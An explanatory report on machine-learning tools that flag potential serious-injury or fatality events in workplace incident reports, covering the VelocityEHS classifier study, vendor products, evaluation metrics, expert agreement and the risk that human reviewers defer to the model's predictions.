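# Expert review of AI-predicted serious-injury potential in incident reports, and the risk of automation bias

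## Serious-injury potential, model predictions and automation bias

Employers keep written reports of accidents, injuries and near misses at work. Some now use machine-learning models to predict from these reports which events could have killed or seriously injured someone, then ask a safety expert to confirm or reject each prediction. The expert is supposed to catch the model's mistakes, but it is an open question whether experts do, because people sometimes follow automated advice even when the evidence in front of them shows that it is wrong. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias.

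### Events that could have been worse

An incident report usually consists of a short narrative in the writer's own words and fixed fields for the date, place, type of event, injury and equipment involved. It need not describe an injury. The US National Safety Council's glossary, *SIF Prevention Model Definitions and Key Terms*, defines an incident as any event in which someone suffered work-related harm or could have.

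In a hypothetical case, a fitter on a scaffold drops a wrench. It falls twelve metres, reaches about 55 km/h and lands half a metre from a labourer walking underneath. The supervisor writes: "Wrench dropped from scaffold, approx. 12 metres, landed beside labourer. No injury." The fixed fields read "near miss", "injury: none", "days lost: 0". Although the outcome was trivial, this may be the most serious event on the site that month, because the wrench could have seriously injured or killed the labourer if it had landed half a metre closer.

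Safety managers use the term serious injury or fatality (SIF) for an event that killed someone or caused life-threatening or life-altering harm. A potential serious injury or fatality (PSIF) is an event that did no such harm but plausibly could have. NSC divides PSIF events by what prevented the harm. If a net had caught the wrench, the event would count as "controlled" because a safeguard worked. In the invented case, the labourer escaped serious harm only by luck, so the event is "uncontrolled".

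Interest in what might have happened comes partly from injury statistics. *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, a study of incidents at seven multinational companies published by the American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP), starts from a puzzle in the US figures, where the rate of non-fatal recordable injuries (those that employers must enter in an official log) had fallen by 34% over ten years but the fatality rate by only 12.5%. The gap has not closed since. Insurance Journal (2016) reported 3.0 recordable cases per 100 full-time workers in private industry for 2015, and NSC's *Work-related Incident Rate Trends* gives 2.3 for 2024, a fall of nearly a quarter. Over the same years fatal injuries went from 3.4 to 3.3 per 100,000 workers, with a peak of 3.7 in 2022, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fatal work injuries down in 2024* (2026). The comparison is rough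 because the fatality rate covers all workers and the recordable rate only private industry, and because deaths are only one part of SIF.

Safety programmes had long assumed that reducing minor injuries would also reduce serious ones. SAIF's *Preventing serious injuries and fatalities (SIFs)*, a guide from an Oregon insurer, now advises employers to abandon that theory. The ASSP study suggests the theory fails because minor injuries, though more common than serious ones, mostly come from hazards that are unlikely to kill anyone. An employer can therefore prevent many back strains without making falls from height less likely. When the researchers read random samples of ordinary reports, they judged that 21% of all reported cases had SIF potential. Among non-serious injuries, the share ranged from 10% to 36%, depending on the company. These figures are probably higher than they would be for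 a complete injury log, because the study excluded ergonomic injuries, which are seldom life-threatening.

In the study's example, one worker breaks a foot by stepping on a rock in the car park and another breaks a foot when a forklift drives over it, but the two entries look identical in the official log.

The definition of serious-injury potential is not fully settled. The ASSP researchers asked whether the exposure, if repeated, could "reasonably and realistically" have ended in death or serious injury. SAIF lists broken bones as an example of serious injury, alongside paralysis and amputation, so read literally, both broken feet would already count as serious. The American standard for safety metrics, Z16.1-2022, gives no single definition of SIF, and ASSP's *Leading the Charge* defends the omission as deliberate flexibility. A model trained on one employer's labels reproduces the definition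 that employer used.

### From a report to a flag

To find every PSIF by hand, an expert has to read every report, and few employers can spare the time. This makes text classifiers, programs that sort documents into categories, appealing. The safety-software company VelocityEHS, for example, has built one using its customers' records.

The simplest classifier is a list of words and phrases, each with a weight. A fitting procedure sets the weights using past labelled reports, so that words common in PSIF reports get positive weights and words common in harmless ones get negative weights. For a new report, the program adds the weights of the listed words and phrases it finds to a starting value. Suppose the starting value is −3.0, "scaffold" adds 1.6, "dropped" 1.2 and "metres" 0.5, while "no injury" subtracts 0.7. The wrench report then totals −0.4. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−total)),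 converts the total to a score between 0 and 1, in this case 0.40. Newer classifiers use a language model to turn the whole narrative into several hundred numbers that reflect word order and context, but they still produce a score between 0 and 1. The score can be read as a probability only if it matches the actual share of PSIF reports, so that about 40 in 100 reports scoring 0.40 are PSIF.

To turn scores into decisions, someone has to choose a threshold, and the program flags every report that scores at or above it. The program would flag the wrench report for expert review at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.5.

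Two fractions describe how well the flags work. Precision is the share of flagged reports that truly are PSIF, and recall is the share of all true PSIF reports that the model flags. Suppose an employer has 1,000 reports, of which 100 are PSIF, and the model flags 150, of which 75 are PSIF:

- Precision = PSIF reports flagged ÷ all reports flagged = 75/150 = 50%
- Recall = PSIF reports flagged ÷ all PSIF reports = 75/100 = 75%

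Lowering the threshold produces more flags. Recall rises or stays the same, but precision usually falls because the extra flags go to reports the model scored lower. Accuracy is a poor measure here because the model in the example classifies 900 of 1,000 reports correctly (75 flagged and 825 left unflagged), and a program that never flagged anything would also classify 900 correctly.

Calculating any of these numbers requires a reference label, the answer that counts as correct. A panel of experts usually supplies it, and experts do not always agree.

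### Where the expert comes in

Experts have the least work if they review only the reports that the model flags. In the example, an expert would read 150 reports instead of 1,000 and could remove the 75 false flags. But the expert would never see the 25 PSIF reports that the model missed, so even a perfect reviewer couldn't raise recall above 75%. With a threshold of 0.5, the wrench incident is among those the expert wouldn't see.

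Another method is to review the reports with scores closest to the threshold, where the model is expected to err most often and an hour of expert time should correct the most mistakes. An employer who reviewed every report scoring between 0.35 and 0.65 would catch the wrench report, which scored 0.40. But if a hurried supervisor had written only "Wrench dropped. No injury.", the same weights would give a score of 0.08, and the report would go unreviewed, as would any other error with a confident score.

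Random review selects reports regardless of their scores. If the expert reads 100 of the 1,000, about ten will be PSIF, including two or three that the model missed. The expert spends most of the time on events with no serious potential, but the employer gets an estimate of how the model performs on the whole collection, including the reports it leaves unflagged.

How an employer selects reports for review is separate from whether the expert sees the model's predictions. In a random sample, the expert can label each report blind, without seeing the prediction, or with the prediction shown. If the expert knows that a queue contains only flagged reports, the review cannot be blind, because the expert knows the prediction for each report before reading it.

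### Automation bias and what resembles it

Automation bias became a concern in other kinds of work, where its consequences were easier to see. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examine Tesla's Autopilot, incidents with Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and air defence in the US Army and Navy. They warn that the bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users to make obvious errors.

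Automation bias takes two forms. An error of commission means following a wrong suggestion. For example, the model flags a report about a wrench that slid off a low shelf and landed beside someone's boot, and the expert confirms the flag although the narrative gives the height as 30 centimetres. An error of omission means missing something because the system did not flag it. For example, the expert sees no flag beside the report of the wrench that fell from the scaffold and moves on, although the narrative includes "12 metres" and "landed beside labourer". Confirming a false flag wastes an investigation, whereas missing the scaffold report leaves people walking under a scaffold that still has no net.

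Both definitions require that the expert could have spotted the model's error. If the narrative contains only "Wrench dropped. No injury", an expert who accepts a wrong prediction has made a mistake, but it hardly counts as automation bias.

Anchoring, which is easy to confuse with automation bias, is the influence of a first number or opinion, from any source, on a later judgement. An expert who would have rated the wrench 8 out of 10 for potential severity might settle on 6 after seeing a model score of 0.40, or after seeing "low" in the supervisor's handwriting. One way to tell the two biases apart is to tell experts that the same suggestion came from a colleague. If they follow it just as often, the effect isn't specific to the model.

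Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias: people discount advice because an algorithm produced it, and so reject good predictions along with bad ones. Trust can also be justified. An expert who has checked a model over several hundred reports and found it reliable on, say, falls from height has good reason to accept its predictions about them quickly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. A person can overrule a system they trust, or follow one they distrust because they have nothing better. Under the definition the review adopts, reliance is appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference, which questionnaires about trust do not measure.

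### Counting right and wrong acceptances

Measuring automation bias requires knowing whether each prediction was right and whether the reviewer accepted it. Suppose an expert reviews all 1,000 reports from the example and sees the model's prediction, "PSIF" or "not PSIF", for each one.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Prediction wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
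| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

Over-reliance means accepting wrong predictions. Its rate is calculated only from the row of wrong predictions, so it is 60/100, or 60%. Under-reliance means rejecting right predictions, and its rate is calculated only from the row of right predictions, so it is 30/900, or about 3%. Dividing the 60 accepted wrong predictions by all 1,000 reports would give 6%, which would understate over-reliance.

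The reviewer may also have accepted one type of error more often than the other, which the total of 60 does not show. Of the 100 wrong predictions, 75 were false flags and 25 were missed PSIF reports. If the reviewer accepted 40 of the false flags and 20 of the misses, the acceptance rates were 53% for false flags and 80% for misses.

This reviewer accepted 93% of the model's predictions. A manager might take that figure as proof of a good model, or of a rubber stamp, and it supports neither reading. If q is the share of predictions that are right, u the under-reliance rate and o the over-reliance rate, then

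acceptance rate = q(1 − u) + (1 − q)o.

Even when q is known, that equation has two unknowns. If q is 90%, a 93% acceptance rate over 1,000 predictions could come from a reviewer who accepts all 900 right predictions and 30 of the wrong ones, or from one who accepts all 100 wrong predictions and rejects 70 right ones. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more extreme example, in which a system is right two-thirds of the time and people follow two-thirds of its recommendations. Depending on which recommendations they overrule, they can be right in every case or in only one case out of three. Yet *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recounts that research on advice has typically measured reliance as acceptance. Acceptance is also the easiest measure for a review system to log, since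 it needs no reference label.

The completed table still does not show whether automation bias is at work, because the reviewer who left the wrench unflagged might have judged it harmless without any model. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states as a rule that reliance cannot be inferred when a person's first judgement already matches the advice. Suppose a blind first reading had shown that the reviewer would have made 35 of the 60 mistakes unaided. That leaves 65 wrong predictions on which the reviewer's first judgement was right. The reviewer kept that judgement on 40 of them and switched to the model's on 25, or 38%. Some researchers use "over-reliance" only for this narrower rate, so two studies can report very different rates for the same behaviour. Below, the term means the acceptance of wrong predictions, unless a study's design allows the narrower sense.

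The narrower figure requires a record of what people think before they see the prediction. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed obtained this record by having participants decide first and revise afterwards, though 20 of the 22 tested novices rather than people who knew the field. For cases where participants see the advice from the start, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares their decisions with those of a control group that worked on the same cases without AI. It treats the share of the control group that disagreed with the AI as the share of decisions the advice could have changed.

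## How workplace-safety software predicts serious-injury potential

VelocityEHS has published the most detailed account of a PSIF classifier. Its researchers trained one on customers' incident reports and described the test in *Automatic identification of incidents involving potential serious injuries and fatalities (PSIF)* (*Scientific Reports*, 2024), which they call the first study of its kind. Other vendors mostly publish product pages, which show what a tool does but not how well it works.

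### Labels from experts and from ticked boxes

The researchers began with nearly 2.2 million records that consenting customers had entered between 2012 and 2022. To train a classifier, they needed examples of both PSIF and harmless events, but they had very few confirmed PSIF records and no confirmed harmless ones.

Some customers had tagged reports as PSIF themselves, though the vast majority had never assigned anyone to do it. The researchers did not know how reliable the tags were, so they asked three occupational safety experts to discuss each tagged record together. The experts unanimously upheld almost every tag. They were unsure about two records, which the researchers left unlabelled. The review confirmed 2,734 PSIF records, or 0.12% of the collection.

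The near-unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks. The panel was not blind, because its task was to confirm tags that customers had already applied. The experts also heard one another's opinions before they settled on an answer, so their three votes are not three independent judgements. And they reviewed only tagged records, which means that a panel inclined to approve everything would have produced almost the same result. (Any influence of the tags would count as anchoring, since people had applied them.)

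Another innocent explanation is that customers who tag at all probably tag the obvious cases. The researchers describe most of the records as clear-cut, such as a projectile that narrowly misses someone. Their example of a hard case is an employee who works through a migraine and makes a harmless mistake, which requires the panel to imagine whether a different mistake could have been serious.

About 2,700 positives were too few, so the researchers added weak labels. With their experts' help, they chose fields in which a "yes" strongly suggests a PSIF, and labelled a record positive if any of those fields said "yes", without anyone reading the narratives. This raised the number of positives to about 70,000. They labelled every other record negative, including reports that no expert had assessed. If the supervisor who reported the falling wrench had ticked none of the chosen boxes, that report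 would have been used in training as an example of a harmless event.

The researchers do not name the chosen fields when they describe the method. Their word counts suggest what the positives contain. In the field for the worker's task, the two most common words are "walking" and "truck" across all incidents, but "plant" and "ammonia" across PSIF incidents. In the field for the agent of the accident, "chemical" is the second most common word in PSIF records but is not in the top five for all incidents. The positives may therefore lean towards chemical releases, and a model trained on them might recognise an ammonia leak more reliably than a dropped tool. The researchers give no results by type of event, so readers cannot check whether this happens.

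They then dropped older records, reasoning that recent data are usually more reliable, but they were much more reluctant to drop positives than negatives. They also dropped most of the fields that customers rarely filled in. This left about 783,000 records with 28 fields, and about 47,000 of the records (6%) were positive.

The researchers also removed the fields that had generated the weak labels. Otherwise the model could have scored well just by learning to read those fields. The precaution is sensible but may be incomplete, because other fields can contain the same information. For example, if one of the removed fields had recorded whether a chemical was released, the field for the quantity released would still show that.

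### From a record to a score

DistilBERT, a compact language model, converts each free-text field into a list of numbers. Simpler rules convert the drop-down choices, short phrases, quantities and dates, and the program joins the results into one long list per record. XGBoost then turns that list into a score between 0 and 1. It uses many small decision trees, built in sequence so that each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

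An automatic search chose the model's settings, including the threshold for a flag. It tried many combinations and looked for the one with the highest F2 on records held back for the purpose. F2 is one of a family of measures that combine precision and recall:

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

A β above 1 makes recall count for more. With β = 2, the formula can be rewritten in terms of the number of PSIF reports flagged, the number missed and the number of false flags:

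F2 = 5 × flagged PSIF ÷ (5 × flagged PSIF + 4 × missed PSIF + false flags)

The F2 score weighs each missed PSIF as much as four false flags. A model with 48% precision and 94% recall gets an F2 of 0.79. Swapping the two figures would lower F2 to 0.53 but leave F1, which weights precision and recall equally, unchanged.

The researchers favoured recall because safety experts told them that a missed PSIF is worse than a false flag. If a PSIF goes unnoticed, nobody introduces controls, and the same event may recur and kill someone. A false flag takes up some of a reviewer's time. The researchers chose β = 2, which weights a missed PSIF four times as heavily as a false flag, by trying different values, so the weighting is not an estimate of how much worse a missed PSIF is.

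The researchers held back 20% of the records for the final test and compared their model with simpler ones. Two of these used weighted word counts instead of DistilBERT, and two used logistic regression, which converts a sum of weights to a score, as described in the first section.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, logistic regression | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Word counts, XGBoost | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
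| DistilBERT, logistic regression | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| DistilBERT, XGBoost (the proposed model) | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.79 |

The language model mainly helped by reducing false flags. XGBoost with word counts had slightly higher recall, although the researchers point out that a lower threshold would raise the language model's recall.

### What the reported precision measures

The test set contained about 157,000 reports, of which about 9,400 had a positive label. The model flagged about 18,400 reports, of which around 8,800 had a positive label and 9,600 did not. It missed about 560 positives.

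The panel had confirmed at most 2,734 of the 47,000 positives (less than 6%), and the rest were weak labels. A random fifth of the data would contain no more than about 550 confirmed records, roughly as many positives as the model missed. A model could therefore reach the reported recall of 94% while missing nearly every PSIF the experts had confirmed. This is unlikely, but reporting recall separately for the confirmed records would have ruled it out.

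Precision has the same problem, and the measured figure of 48% could be too high or too low. Of every 100 flagged reports, 48 had a positive label and 52 did not. Suppose experts read all 100 blind and judged 90% of the 48 to be PSIF, and also 30% of the 52, because those reports described dangerous events for which nobody had ticked a box. Precision measured against the experts' judgments would then be 59%. If they instead judged only 60% of the 48 and 5% of the 52 to be PSIF, it would be 31%. The test gives no basis for choosing between these figures, because the researchers had no records that an expert had read and judged harmless.

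Many of the negatives may really have been PSIF. The ASSP researchers put the share of reports with serious potential at 21%, compared with 6% positives here. The comparison is loose because the two collections differ in their definitions and mix of events. But if 21% of the test records were truly PSIF, there would be about 33,000 of them, and a model that flagged 18,400 reports could have found at most 56%. To estimate the missed cases properly, experts would need to read a random sample of unflagged reports.

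The filtering probably inflated the precision too, because it raised the share of positive records from about 3% to 6%. With 3% positives, a model with the same recall and false-positive rate would have a precision of about 32%, because it would have more negatives to flag by mistake for each PSIF it found.

The researchers split the data so that the training and test sets had the same share of positives, but they do not describe keeping customers or years separate. Reports from the same site, written in the same house style, could therefore have been in both sets. The model may not do as well for an employer whose reports were not in the data.

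### The reviewer on whom the argument rests

About half of the model's flags were wrong according to the test labels. The VelocityEHS researchers call the effect of these errors insignificant. They argue that customers review every nomination, so a reviewer will uphold one of every two flagged reports and disregard the other, and that flagged reports are a small part of the total. The test results support the second argument, since the model flagged about 12% of the records, which would have left a reviewer with 88% fewer to read.

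The first point assumes that reviewers reject the wrong flags, which the study did not test. Suppose the labels are correct, and reviewers of the 18,400 flagged reports confirmed all 8,800 with a positive label and, out of haste or deference, half of the 9,600 without one. More than a third of the 13,600 reports confirmed as PSIF would then be false positives, and the employer would spend time investigating each of them. The mistake would also be hard to notice, because a manager who calculated precision from the reviewers' decisions would get 74% instead of 48%. Each wrong flag that reviewers accepted would raise that figure.

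The researchers say that most of their customers do not devote resources to identifying PSIF by hand, which is why confirmed labels were so scarce. Those customers would now supply the reviewers, which gives some reason to doubt that the reports would be read carefully. Reviewers may well read them carefully, since one report in eight is much less work than all of them, but someone would have to check whether they do.

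### How the current product works

VelocityEHS released AI PSIF Insights on 1 July 2025. The product gives written reasons for its predictions, whereas the classifier in the study produced only a score, so the product must contain at least one component that the study did not test. The published precision and recall therefore may not apply to the product.

The process begins when someone enters a description of the incident and presses a button labelled "Ask Vēlo". According to VelocityEHS's *How to Use the AI Description Analyzer*, the program rates the description from 1 to 5 and suggests improvements, such as clarifying what people did or adding detail. Scores of 1 and 2 mean the text is vague or lacks critical information, and the PSIF tool requires a score of at least 3.

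An investigator can then press a second button to request an assessment of the incident's potential. According to VelocityEHS, this button appears only if the investigator has answered "no" when asked whether the event was an actual serious injury or fatality, someone has used the description tool, and the score is 3 or higher. The program returns "PSIF" or "not a PSIF", along with its reasons. The investigator accepts or rejects the assessment, and the system logs the decision, which may trigger an email to managers. A record closed without a decision remains "Pending".

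Investigators do not have to record their own judgement about PSIF before seeing the program's. Only one of the three conditions involves a judgement, and it concerns the harm that actually occurred. VelocityEHS makes the AI tools optional, so an investigator who already has an opinion can enter it by hand without consulting the program. An employer could also tell its staff to write down a first opinion somewhere else. Without such a rule, the log would lack the first judgement needed to tell how often a wrong verdict from the program had led an investigator to change a correct one. An accepted verdict would also make a doubtful label for retraining the model, since it might only repeat the model's prediction.

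The person who decides does not have to be a safety expert either. VelocityEHS lets anyone who has permission to edit the record use the tool. That person may be an experienced safety manager at some employers and the supervisor who wrote the report at others.

The explicit "not a PSIF" verdict changes how an error of omission can happen. Unlike a reviewer who works from a queue of flagged reports, the investigator of the falling wrench would have the report open, read an argument that it was not a PSIF, and either agree or object. The investigator could catch the mistake, but might also be persuaded by the argument.

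The product treats very short reports differently. "Wrench dropped. No injury." would presumably score 1 or 2, so the investigator would have to improve the description or decide without the program's help. Either would be better than a confident prediction based on four words. If nobody did either, the record would show only a dash, which VelocityEHS also uses for records where the PSIF question does not apply.

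The company's marketing makes the tool sound more automatic than its help pages do. At the launch, VelocityEHS (2025) announced that the tool "automatically flags PSIF incidents" while people validate the results, and VelocityEHS's *Safety Incident Management* (2026), a capability sheet, still advertises automatic detection. According to the help pages, which are more specific, the tool assesses a report only when somebody asks it to. If they are right, the tool doesn't assess the reports that nobody thinks to check, where a PSIF is most likely to go unnoticed.

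VelocityEHS's advice to buyers also affects what reviewers expect. In the company's white paper *Why EHS Professionals Can't Afford to Ignore AI*, Molé and Penfield write that the algorithm's accuracy "reduces potential for human error". Penfield is the company's vice-president for research and machine learning. Reviewers who believe this claim may expect the program to correct them, although the case for tolerating false flags depends on reviewers overruling it when it is wrong.

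### The test a reviewer should apply

Reviewers need criteria for recognizing and rejecting a wrong verdict. VelocityEHS's *PSIF Practical Operational Guide* lists four questions. Was there a credible high-energy hazard? Was a worker in the path of the energy under the conditions at the time? Were physical controls missing, ineffective or bypassed? Could a small change have led to serious harm? An event is a PSIF only if all four answers are yes.

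The scaffold wrench seems to pass, although the first question takes some judgement. A half-kilogram wrench that falls twelve metres lands with about 59 joules of energy, well below the guide's threshold of roughly 1,500 joules. The guide warns against using that threshold as a strict cutoff, and a reviewer who did so would reject a correct flag.

If a net had caught the wrench, whether the event counted as a PSIF would depend on which definition the reviewer used. NSC would call it a "controlled" PSIF. Under the VelocityEHS guide it would not be a PSIF, because a physical control worked, and the guide gives the similar example of a tool that falls inside a barricaded area. VelocityEHS is not entirely consistent, though. Its *What is a PSIF (Potential Serious Injury or Fatality)?* uses the example of a hose that bursts and sprays acid at a wall when nobody is there, which appears to fail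 the guide's second question.

The guide also has users classify an event as a PSIF when they are unsure. This makes sense if missing a PSIF is far worse than investigating an event needlessly, but it makes automation bias harder to measure. A reviewer who accepts a doubtful flag may be deferring to the program or following the guide, and the log would look the same in both cases.

### Other ways to find serious potential

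Benchmark Gensuite, another safety-software company, has an advisor that runs automatically. According to the company's *Improving Serious Injury Risk Visibility with AI-Powered PSI Analysis*, the advisor evaluates incident reports, safety observations and workers' concerns as they arrive, and compares them with more than 77,000 records of actual serious injuries and deaths. Investigators get a classification, a confidence rating and a severity score. Continuous evaluation prevents reports from going unassessed because nobody requested an assessment, but it also makes reviewers likely to see the program's assessment early.

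The company claims an accuracy above 85% but doesn't describe a test. Even if the figure is right, it is weak evidence that the software can identify potential serious injuries and fatalities (PSIF), because a program that never flagged anything would have been 94% accurate on the VelocityEHS test labels.

Benchmark Gensuite leaves the final judgement to investigators, but it developed the tool partly to save them time. Porter (2026), the company's chief customer officer, recalls in *Aligning AI Use with Organizational Priorities* that PSIF detection was one of its first AI projects, and that the aim was to identify dangerous situations without "hours of manual classification and review". That aim is reasonable, but an employer that buys the tool to reduce reviewing may not leave reviewers enough time to disagree with the predictions.

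ISN, which manages information about contractors, built a classifier to predict which incidents had actually been serious or fatal, and left potential SIF for later work. ConstructConnect reports that ISN trained the classifier on severe-injury records from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration and ran it on more than 60,000 recordable incidents. It identified 18,181 as serious or fatal. The most common injuries among these were sprains, strains and tears of the lower limbs, an odd result for a classifier meant to find life-altering harm, and the article gives no error rates that would help to explain it. The wrench report would not have been in the data because nobody was hurt.

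*Identifying Serious Injury and Fatality Precursors* (2021), from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), summarises a project in which researchers trained a program on government descriptions of deaths in the power sector. They then applied it to more than 100,000 safety records from electricity companies and produced a ranking of "fatality modes" such as tree cutting, falls from height and vehicle accidents. A safety manager can use the ranking to decide where to look first, but it doesn't include predictions for individual reports that a reviewer could confirm or reject.

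DEKRA, a consulting firm, tried to train a language model to judge serious-injury potential, then recommended a simpler method. In *Using artificial intelligence to identify serious injury and fatality potential*, a Safety+Health column that appears to date from 2021, the firm reports acceptable accuracy only in circumstances it calls rare. The main obstacle was missing detail. Judging a fall from a ladder requires knowing how far the person fell, whether they fell backwards and what they landed on, and DEKRA seldom found all of this in the thousands of narratives it read.

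Jargon was another obstacle. One report described a "can" that dropped in an aisle and nearly hit an employee. At that company, a can was a 40-foot cargo container. A reviewer who works at the site would know this and could correct the model immediately, while a reviewer at a distant head office might picture a tin of paint and agree with the model. If the narrative omits the height of a fall, neither reviewer can improve on the model's prediction without asking someone.

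DEKRA's alternative, described in a second Safety+Health column, is a questionnaire based on expert logic. The user chooses the type of exposure and then answers a few questions specific to it. For a fall, the questions are whether the person fell more than 3.9 feet (about 1.2 metres), whether they fell backwards, whether there were serious hazards where they landed, and whether they were reasonably likely to have been higher than 3.9 feet. A yes to any of these questions means the event had serious potential.

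This removes some subjectivity, but less than the firm claims, because someone still has to choose the right exposure and judge what is "reasonably likely". Its advantage against automation bias is that the person has to establish the facts before any verdict appears. A reviewer who disagrees with the result can also trace it to a particular answer. But somebody has to answer the questions for every incident, which is the labour the classifiers are meant to save.

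### Large language models

DEKRA's difficulties predate today's large language models, which can handle much more jargon and could apply a written test such as the four VelocityEHS questions without thousands of labelled examples. Published tests of how well these models judge serious-injury potential are hard to find. The nearest work concerns harm that has already happened. *Automatic construction accident report analysis using large language models (LLMs)* (Ahmadi, Muley and Wang, 2025) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini Pro and LLaMA 3.1 on construction accident reports. GPT-4 was the most accurate on most of the attributes tested, and LLaMA was the best at classifying severity. Newer models have since overtaken all four.

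A model can often find the severity of an injury in the text, because the writer has recorded the outcome. Rating potential severity requires a judgement about something that did not happen. In the wrench report, nobody was injured but someone could have died, so a model could classify recorded severity perfectly and still miss the PSIF. A fair test would need reports that experts had labelled blind, including many that nobody had tagged as dangerous. The VelocityEHS researchers had 2.2 million records but no such set.

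## How far experts agree with one another

Blind expert labels would test a PSIF model better than ticked boxes do, but experts who label blind don't always agree. If two experts disagree about a report, one of them will override the model whichever prediction it makes. An override shows only that the expert and the model disagree. In the first section's worked example, 30 of the 70 predictions the reviewer rejected were right, so 43% of the overrides introduced a mistake.

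### A tool at 70 feet

The most direct evidence comes from the Edison Electric Institute (EEI), the association of investor-owned electricity companies in the United States. *Safety Classification and Learning (SCL) Model* (Hallowell, 2023) describes a survey in which 113 practitioners used existing methods to judge whether each of four invented cases was a PSIF, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In every case, a worker is 70 feet (21 metres) up with an 8-pound (3.6 kg) tool.

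| Case | Answered "PSIF" | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tool not dropped; no lanyard, no protection for the work below | 68% | 4.5 |
| Tool falls to the ground; no protection for the work below; nobody hurt | 93% | 4.9 |
| Lanyard catches the dropped tool; no protection for the work below | 62% | 4.5 |
| Lanyard catches the dropped tool; a barrier keeps people out | 35% | 4.4 |

Hallowell gives the average agreement as 65%. That figure matches the average share of "PSIF" answers, which is a poor measure of agreement because a unanimous "no" would lower it. A better measure is the chance that two randomly chosen practitioners give the same answer. This is 87% for the tool that fell to the ground and between 53% and 56% for each of the other cases, compared with 50% if they had answered by tossing coins. Practitioners were highly confident in all the cases, even those where they often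 disagreed, so a reviewer's certainty that the model is wrong is weak evidence that it is.

The invented cases probably exaggerate how much experts disagree. They involve lanyards and barriers, where definitions of PSIF conflict, whereas an ordinary injury log contains many events that nobody would call a PSIF. But EEI's working group of 20 safety leaders did no better on ten real cases, with agreement of about 60%. The group split evenly over a case in which a worker fell from 20 feet and a properly used fall-arrest system caught him unhurt. Both halves understood the case, but one thought the system had removed the danger, and the other thought any fall into a harness was a PSIF.

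Other evidence is thin. In the study that ASSP published, the researchers claim inter-rater reliability above 90% for judgements of serious potential after they adopted a set of decision rules. They don't give the number of raters, the number of reports compared or the statistic used. DEKRA, which was promoting a replacement for such rules, wrote in a Safety+Health column that in everyday use people's understanding of the rules erodes and their classifications become inconsistent. Some organisations let one person make every decision, which hides disagreement without resolving it.

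Studies in which safety professionals independently rate a random sample of real reports for PSIF are hard to find, but a road-safety study could serve as a model. In *Accuracy is Not Agreement* (2025), four experts with at least five years' experience in crash analysis independently classified the same 50 crash narratives, in random order, and rated their confidence in ambiguous cases. A similar PSIF study would need more reports, because a random sample of 50 might include only five PSIF cases.

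### Agreement beyond chance

Percentage agreement is misleading when a category is rare, because two experts who call nearly everything harmless will nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of reports on which the two experts would agree if each handed out labels at random, at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose experts A and B each read the same 1,000 reports:

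| | B: PSIF | B: not PSIF | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: PSIF | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| A: not PSIF | 25 | 930 | 955 |
| Total | 45 | 955 | 1,000 |

Experts A and B agree on 950 of 1,000 reports, or 95%. Each labels 4.5% of the reports as having potential for serious injury or fatality (PSIF), so chance agreement is 0.045 × 0.045 + 0.955 × 0.955 = 0.914. Kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.914) ÷ (1 − 0.914), or about 0.42. This low value reflects real disagreement about which reports are PSIF, because B gives that label to only 20 of the 45 reports that A does.

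If each expert had called half the reports PSIF and they had still agreed on 95%, kappa would have been 0.90. Kappas from collections with different shares of PSIF reports are therefore not directly comparable. For the four tool cases, a multi-rater version of kappa is about 0.19, but four hand-made cases are too few for a stable estimate. Kappa can't be calculated for the VelocityEHS panel because its members decided together.

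### Codes for what happened

Researchers have measured agreement more thoroughly for codes that describe an injury. Scott, Hirabayashi and colleagues (2022), in *Ensuring data quality and maximizing efficiency in coding agricultural and forestry injuries*, tested the Bureau of Labor Statistics' Occupational Injury and Illness Classification System. After training, nine staff members of an agricultural safety centre coded 1,258 ambulance reports from Maine and New Hampshire. They worked in pairs, a veteran with a newcomer where possible, and both members of a pair coded the same records independently. After 25 records, each pair compared codes and took any disagreement they couldn't settle to the whole team.

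| What the code describes | Kappa between coders |
|---|---|
| Event or exposure | 0.85 |
| Part of body | 0.75 |
| Primary source of injury | 0.73 |
| Nature of injury | 0.57 |
| Secondary source of injury | 0.26 |

These kappas are for the broadest level of each code. The secondary source, a further object that contributed to the injury, illustrates the rare-category problem because coders seldom assign one. It has the lowest kappa, yet the coders gave the same two-digit code for nearly 80% of records, the highest share of the five. For the event, the coders agreed well on the broad type but gave the same full four-digit code for only 54% of records.

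Each coder agreed better with the final code than with the other coder, with a kappa of 0.92 for the event and 0.52 for the secondary source. This comparison overstates how well the coders performed, because the final code came from their own answers. An employer that bases reference labels on its reviewers' decisions would overstate their performance in the same way.

Agreement can be higher when experts only sort what a text states. In *Structuring occupational accident narratives for cross-sector safety analysis* (2026), two accident analysts independently assigned each factual statement in four collections to one of four roles, such as accident event or resulting harm. Kappa ranged from 0.83 to 0.91. But in one company's reports, they often disagreed about whether a blow to the body with no mention of injury was an event or harm, although the guidelines covered this.

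Scott and colleagues noticed that coders make assumptions when a narrative is unclear, for instance that an injury was unintentional. Someone judging PSIF has to make assumptions much more often, because the serious outcome never occurred.

### Replacing impressions with rules

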